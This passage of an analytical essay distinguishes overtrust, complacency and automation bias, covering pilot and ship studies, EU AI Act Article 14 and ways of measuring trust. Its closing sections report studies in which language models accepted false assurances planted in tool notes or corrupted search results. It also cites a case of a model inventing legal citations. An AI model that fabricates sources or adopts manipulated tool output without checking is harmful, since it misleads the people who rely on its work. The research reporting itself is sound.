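A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. One idea for breast screening is to make clinicians record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks, so that they have to search the whole image themselves. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this would not help if clinicians were missing cancers because of a higher threshold for recalling women. If they were missing cancers because they were short of time, the extra step could make the problem worse.

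If people trust a system too much in some situations and too little in others, the obvious remedy is to show them when it is likely to be right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw continually updated information about the system's confidence.

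The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that case-by-case information can improve both trust and performance. It does not show that the improvement in trust caused the improvement in performance, since a low confidence reading is also a direct hint to try something else.

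Such a display would help operator B but not operator C, who already knows the failure rate. The operator also has to notice the display. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* showed throughout the voyage that its position was unreliable, but nobody noticed.

It may work better to give someone like C a reason to make the effort. Accountability reduced errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but when Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a simulator, their performance did not change significantly. The experiment may have added little accountability, because professional pilots already answer for their flying every day. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did better, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.

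Instructions to check seem to achieve little by themselves. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the experiment in which a second crew member made no difference. The experimenters also told some crews beforehand that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. The rest also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. According to Skitka's fuller account, these groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors out of six, and only the crews given the explanation did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen had no significant effect.

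The explanation did not reduce omission errors. One possible reason is that a directive can remind people of the warning and prompt them to check, but nothing prompts them when an alert is missing. They would have to watch the gauges constantly, and knowing about the problem does not free up attention for that.

In a companion simulation at NASA, pairs of professional pilots also showed automation bias. No pilots worked alone, so the study cannot show whether a second pilot helps. On the *Royal Majesty*, a second person helped little. The master visited the bridge repeatedly and asked about the buoys, but he depended on his officers' reports and on displays that used the same GPS data. A second person is most useful as a check if they have a separate source of information.

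The NTSB recommended changes to the equipment as well as to training and watchkeeping. It wanted alarms that continue until someone silences them, and navigation systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. These measures would help whether the officers overtrusted the GPS, trusted its alarm, or stopped looking.

They would not help the judge or the doctor, who already know that the score may be wrong. More accountability could make their decisions worse. A judge who has to answer for every released defendant who reoffends, but not for people detained unnecessarily, has more reason to follow the score. A court could instead protect judges who record a good reason for departing from the score, and review detentions as closely as releases.

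## How research and law on AI use the terms

AI policymakers need to know whether they want to prevent overtrust, complacency or automation bias, but recent texts often use one term, either "automation bias" or "overreliance", for behaviour that could come from any of the three.

### Definitions in reports and reviews

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Taken literally, this describes strong automation bias, because people cannot discount information they have not come across. But the report also includes people who overlook a problem that a system did not flag, who may have seen nothing that contradicted the system.

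One of their main examples is an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of attitude may reflect overtrust. The effect of effort fits the definition less well, since someone can notice a mistake and leave it because fixing it is a nuisance, without believing the system or discounting any evidence.

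Bengio and colleagues do not use separate terms for overtrust and complacency in this discussion. One remedy they mention, helping users form accurate expectations of a system, is aimed at overtrust. Another is the "reliance drill", in which an employer tests whether staff rely too much on AI. A drill could show that an employee accepted wrong output, but not whether the employee believed the output or never looked at it.

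In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour that is typically unintentional. They list automation bias and complacency among the mechanisms that researchers have proposed to explain it. Their account can therefore include all three failures. The word "typically" also allows for deliberate overreliance, such as that of the judge who follows a risk score for self-protection. A definition that required overreliance to be unintentional would exclude such cases.

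Ibrahim and colleagues use a different definition in the same paper to count real incidents. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, defining overreliance as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", which is close to the definition of complacency. The number of such incidents rose as AI came into wider use, but the count measures reported cases of too little checking and is weak evidence of what people believed.

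Romeo and Conti go further in merging the terms. In their review of 35 studies, they treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable "for simplicity" and use "over-trust" as another name for overreliance. This affects which evidence they found, because their main search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance" but not "complacency", and they excluded studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias. They also searched the reference lists of the included studies, which may have turned up some of the work their main search missed.

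Definitions can also change as authors pass them on. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) credits Parasuraman and Manzey with distinguishing complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt that advice without independent verification. This moves the failure to check from the definition of complacency to that of bias. A reader who knew only this version would call a pilot who stops watching the autopilot biased, or would have no term for the behavior, because the autopilot gives no advice.

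### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them keep in mind that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

This wording is broad enough to include relying automatically on a system that almost never fails, which can be sensible. It may not cover omission errors, though, because a missing alert is not obviously an "output".

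The preceding point in Article 14 covers overtrust and complacency without naming them. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, which guards against overtrust, and to monitor its operation, which complacent overseers do inadequately.

However, enabling people to be aware of automation bias does not give them time to check a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. Skitka's experiment is another reason to doubt the requirement, because explaining the two kinds of error to crews reduced only their commission errors.

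Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule requires this check whatever those people believe about the system. How much it helps will probably depend on whether the second person has any information besides the system's match and the first person's opinion.

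None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in the administration of justice
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers

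A system in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

| Text | Overtrust | Complacency | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Only through a remedy | No separate term | Defined as the strong kind, but with examples of both |
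| Ibrahim and colleagues | Assumed to lie behind overreliance | A mechanism of overreliance | A mechanism of overreliance |
| Romeo and Conti | Same as overreliance | Same as automation bias | Defined |
| Article 14 | Covered but not named | Covered but not named | Named, perhaps without omission errors |

### Acceptance as a measure of trust

Researchers who define trust and reliance separately may still measure them in the same way. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies of trust calibration and studies of appropriate reliance both count how often people agree with an AI system and follow it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also lists agreement among the usual behavioural measures of trust, alongside self-reports.

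Agreement with an AI system does not even show that a person relied on it. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor never looks at the system's answers, the two will agree on 74 per cent of the questions, because both will be right on 72 per cent and both wrong on 2 per cent. A researcher who equated agreement with trust would still conclude that the doctor trusted the system a good deal.

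Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that avoid this problem. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The "weight of advice", which Rosbach and colleagues measured in their pathologists, is how far people move towards the AI's answer. Both are better measures of reliance, but people can switch for reasons other than trust. Of the five operators in the previous section, B, C and D would all accept a wrong output, but only B had overestimated the system in general.

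*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found, through think-aloud sessions and interviews, that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The study attributes this to different causes, with trust depending on how much the students thought a source knew and reliance depending more on social factors. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but anyone who had inferred these students' trust from their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they trusted AI more.

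### Measuring trust directly

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's reported trust in an AI system with how well the system performed. In October 2025, 418 adults in the United Kingdom each assessed 15 predictions by a system that classified skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. For each prediction, they saw the image, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. Participants in the top tenth for estimating accuracy could earn a bonus.

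The researchers varied what participants learned beforehand. One group saw no example predictions, and others saw confident examples, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. Each participant also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the system was right.

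Only information about the limitation reliably changed people's ratings, and only their ratings of individual cases. Compared with seeing no examples, it changed the calibration of trust on three of six benchmarks and the calibration of accuracy estimates on four. It made no reliable difference to answers on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident did not matter, and there was no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

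The set of cases seemed to matter far more than the information participants had received. On average, the set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far participants' trust in individual predictions was from the benchmarks, and the information added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

Much of that 31 per cent could come from the way calibration is calculated. Suppose the system is right 60 per cent of the time in one set of cases and 90 per cent in another, and every participant rates their trust at 70. Trust is then 10 points too high for the first set and 20 points too low for the second, so the set explains all the variation in calibration even though nobody has noticed a difference. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set explained only about 6 per cent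 of the variation, which is a better guide to what participants noticed.

The lack of improvement is also less surprising because participants did not see the correct diagnoses. They could judge a prediction only from the image, the scores and a short lesson on the signs of skin cancer. The result therefore doesn't show that people fail to learn from a system's mistakes when they find out about them.

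Participants' three ratings were almost the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. People without special training may not distinguish trusting a prediction from estimating its accuracy, or participants may have repeated their answers because they saw three similar sliders in a row. Either way, questions like these make it hard to test Lee and See's distinction between a belief and an attitude. The study avoids confusing overtrust with overreliance, since participants only gave ratings and never had to act on a prediction.

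### General-purpose language models

The skin lesion system did one task, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare people's trust in the system with its accuracy. That comparison is harder to make for general-purpose language models, for three reasons.

Language models' reliability varies sharply and unpredictably between tasks. Bengio and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged". As of February 2026, leading systems could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level but struggled to count the objects in an image. When a human assistant succeeds at a hard task, that is good evidence that they can do an easy one. A person who reasons the same way about a language model may overtrust it on tasks that seem too simple to check.

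A statement that someone trusts a model too much is incomplete unless it names the task. A lawyer might be right to trust a model to correct grammar but not to find precedents. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. If those lawyers expected real cases, they overtrusted the model for legal research, even if it was good at other tasks. Lee and See call this dependence on the task functional specificity, although a language model has no fixed list of functions, unlike a car, which has only a handful.

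The second reason is that a model can change while its name stays the same. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how language models choose between tools, used a service that always supplied the latest version of a model. The provider updated the model without notice during the study, so a later run used a different model and produced anomalous results, and the researchers had to run the experiments again. An ordinary user has no repeated measurements to reveal such a change. Trust that was accurate last month may now be too high or, if the model has improved, too low.

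The third is that users often cannot tell whether an answer is right. Language models produce false claims as fluently as true ones, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models will make fewer mistakes but that the remaining ones will be harder to detect. Under the simple model of monitoring described earlier, it makes sense to check less often when failures are rarer or checks take more effort. A user who checks a better language model less often is therefore not necessarily complacent, even though the mistakes that get through may be more convincing.

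Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes a known correct output, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and that much real advice lacks all three. They describe a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as shorter, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. Knowing that the tool could be trusted about distance does not settle whether the hiker made a good decision.

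Naming the task answers part of this objection. The hiker's trust was well calibrated for finding the shortest path. If the hiker also assumed that the route accounted for the storm, that was overtrust of the kind Itoh describes, a mistake about the system's function. But the objection holds for questions such as which career to choose, where people may form their preferences during the conversation and the model may influence them. Someone can still overtrust the model's facts about salaries, but there is no success rate for the choice itself.

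Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging open-ended uses by their outcomes, so that a person overrelies if they rely on the model and don't achieve what they wanted. This makes overreliance partly a matter of luck. The hiker would have overrelied on the tool even if the other path was more dangerous, while someone who followed terrible advice and still achieved what they wanted would not have. Their suggestion to record whether users open the sources behind an answer seems more useful, because it measures checking directly and works before anyone knows the outcome.

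### When the user is a language model

Language models now use automated tools, and some researchers apply the same terms to them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how eleven model configurations from four companies looked for security flaws in computer code with notes from an analysis program. The models examined functions with a known flaw and repaired versions of the same functions. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a safety check as present or missing. The models could refute the false notes by reading the code.

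False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The difference between false assurances and false alarms also appeared, on average, in seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, though one of the seven responded to neither.

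The models could often have detected the false assurances. One of them disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 per cent. When Liu and Gao asked that model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. Including an instruction to be careful in the main task did not reliably help, much as instructions to verify did little for Skitka's crews. Giving the model the results of a separate check raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model gained only half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance.

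Two other studies found that models often adopt a tool's output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models adopted corrupted web search results 68 per cent of the time on average. They sometimes did so after questioning the result or stating the correct answer, which resembles strong automation bias. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that models adopted a specialised prediction tool's output almost wholesale, and that stronger models did so more. This is not necessarily a fault, because a model that cannot check a usually reliable tool may do best to accept its output. The code experiment is better evidence of a fault because the model had the means to check.

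These papers call similar behaviour "overreliance", "over-trust" and "automation bias", but the terms do not apply to machines equally well. Automation bias applies most easily because it describes how a decision is made. Researchers can keep the code the same, change only the note, and see whether the model relies on the note instead of its own analysis. Complacency can also apply if there is a record of the model's checks and a justified standard for how many it should make. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record because it may leave out what determined the answer.

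Of the three terms, overtrust is the least certain to apply to a language model. Lee and See define trust as an attitude held by someone who stands to lose if the system fails, and it is not clear that a language model has attitudes or anything to lose. If overtrust means only expecting more of a tool than it can do, researchers could test for it by asking a model how often the analysis program is wrong and comparing the answer with the true rate. If the model gave an accurate figure but still accepted false assurances without checking them, overtrust in this sense would not explain its mistakes.
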